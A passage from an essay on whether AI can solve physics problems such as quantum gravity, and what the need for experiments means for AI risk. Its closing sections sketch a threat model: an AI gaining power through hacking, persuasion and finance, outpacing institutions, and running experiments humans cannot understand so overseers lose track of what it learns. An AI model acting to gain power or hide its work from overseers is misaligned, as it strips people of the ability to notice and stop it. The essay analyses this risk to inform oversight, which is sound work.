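For the first three, the slow part was checking, and AI may soon do most of that too. It isn't yet reliable enough to do it alone in physics. *Vibe physics* describes how the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised Claude through more than 110 drafts of a paper earlier in 2026. He found Claude impressively capable, but so sloppy that he needed his own expertise to judge its accuracy.

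Better checking wouldn't show whether Chandrasekaran's theory describes the real world. His successful comparisons are all with results that physicists already had, and GPT-6 Astra had probably read about them. The physicist at Science 2.0 would be more impressed by a numerical prediction published before the data existed.

Such a prediction would be very hard to test here. A black hole with the mass of the Sun should glow at about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, while the radiation that fills space is at 2.7 degrees, so nobody could detect the glow. Its entropy, in natural units, is about $10^{77}$, while corrections like Sen's are only in the hundreds.

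If AI produces ten times as many plausible theories, and each starts with an equal chance, physicists need about 3.3 more bits of evidence to pick out the right one. This supports Amodei's remark about particle physicists. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and David Deutsch agreed in 2025 that a model that solved quantum gravity and explained how would count as AGI. They would still need a way to tell whether the model had solved the problem.

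A superintelligence might need fewer experiments if it could prove that only one theory is consistent with what physicists already know, much as Lovelock's theorem leaves few alternatives to Einstein's equations. Nobody knows whether there is only one consistent theory of quantum gravity. If there are many, the AI couldn't tell which is right by reasoning alone.

### What the delay is worth

An AI that can't settle quantum gravity could still be dangerous, because how long it has to wait for results depends on the field. A new collider takes decades to build and a drug trial takes years, but a program runs in seconds, and an AI can tell within minutes of conversation whether an argument has worked. The AIs that out-persuaded champion debaters didn't need a laboratory. The need for experiments therefore slows an AI least in some of the fields that matter most for gaining power, such as hacking,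 persuasion and finance. AI research is somewhere in between, because its experiments need a lot of computing but nothing like a new collider.

Even a slowed AI could move too fast for the institutions meant to control it. At Amodei's rate, a government that takes three years to respond to a new technology would be responding to one that was thirty years out of date. His essay is about the benefits of AI, and he didn't offer the bottlenecks as a reason to feel safe.

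The need for experiments makes it less likely that an AI with almost no data will work everything out in private and act before anyone notices. An AI that has to test unfamiliar technology needs equipment, materials and time, and some of its tests will fail where people can see them. This gives people a chance to find out what it is doing and stop it.

That protection depends on people controlling the laboratories and understanding what happens in them. Researchers already have a reason to give up some control, since Claude can do a week of their work overnight. Wright expects that an AI will soon design an experiment that no human can understand. If laboratories run such experiments, the AI will still have to wait for the results, but the people watching may not know what it has learned.
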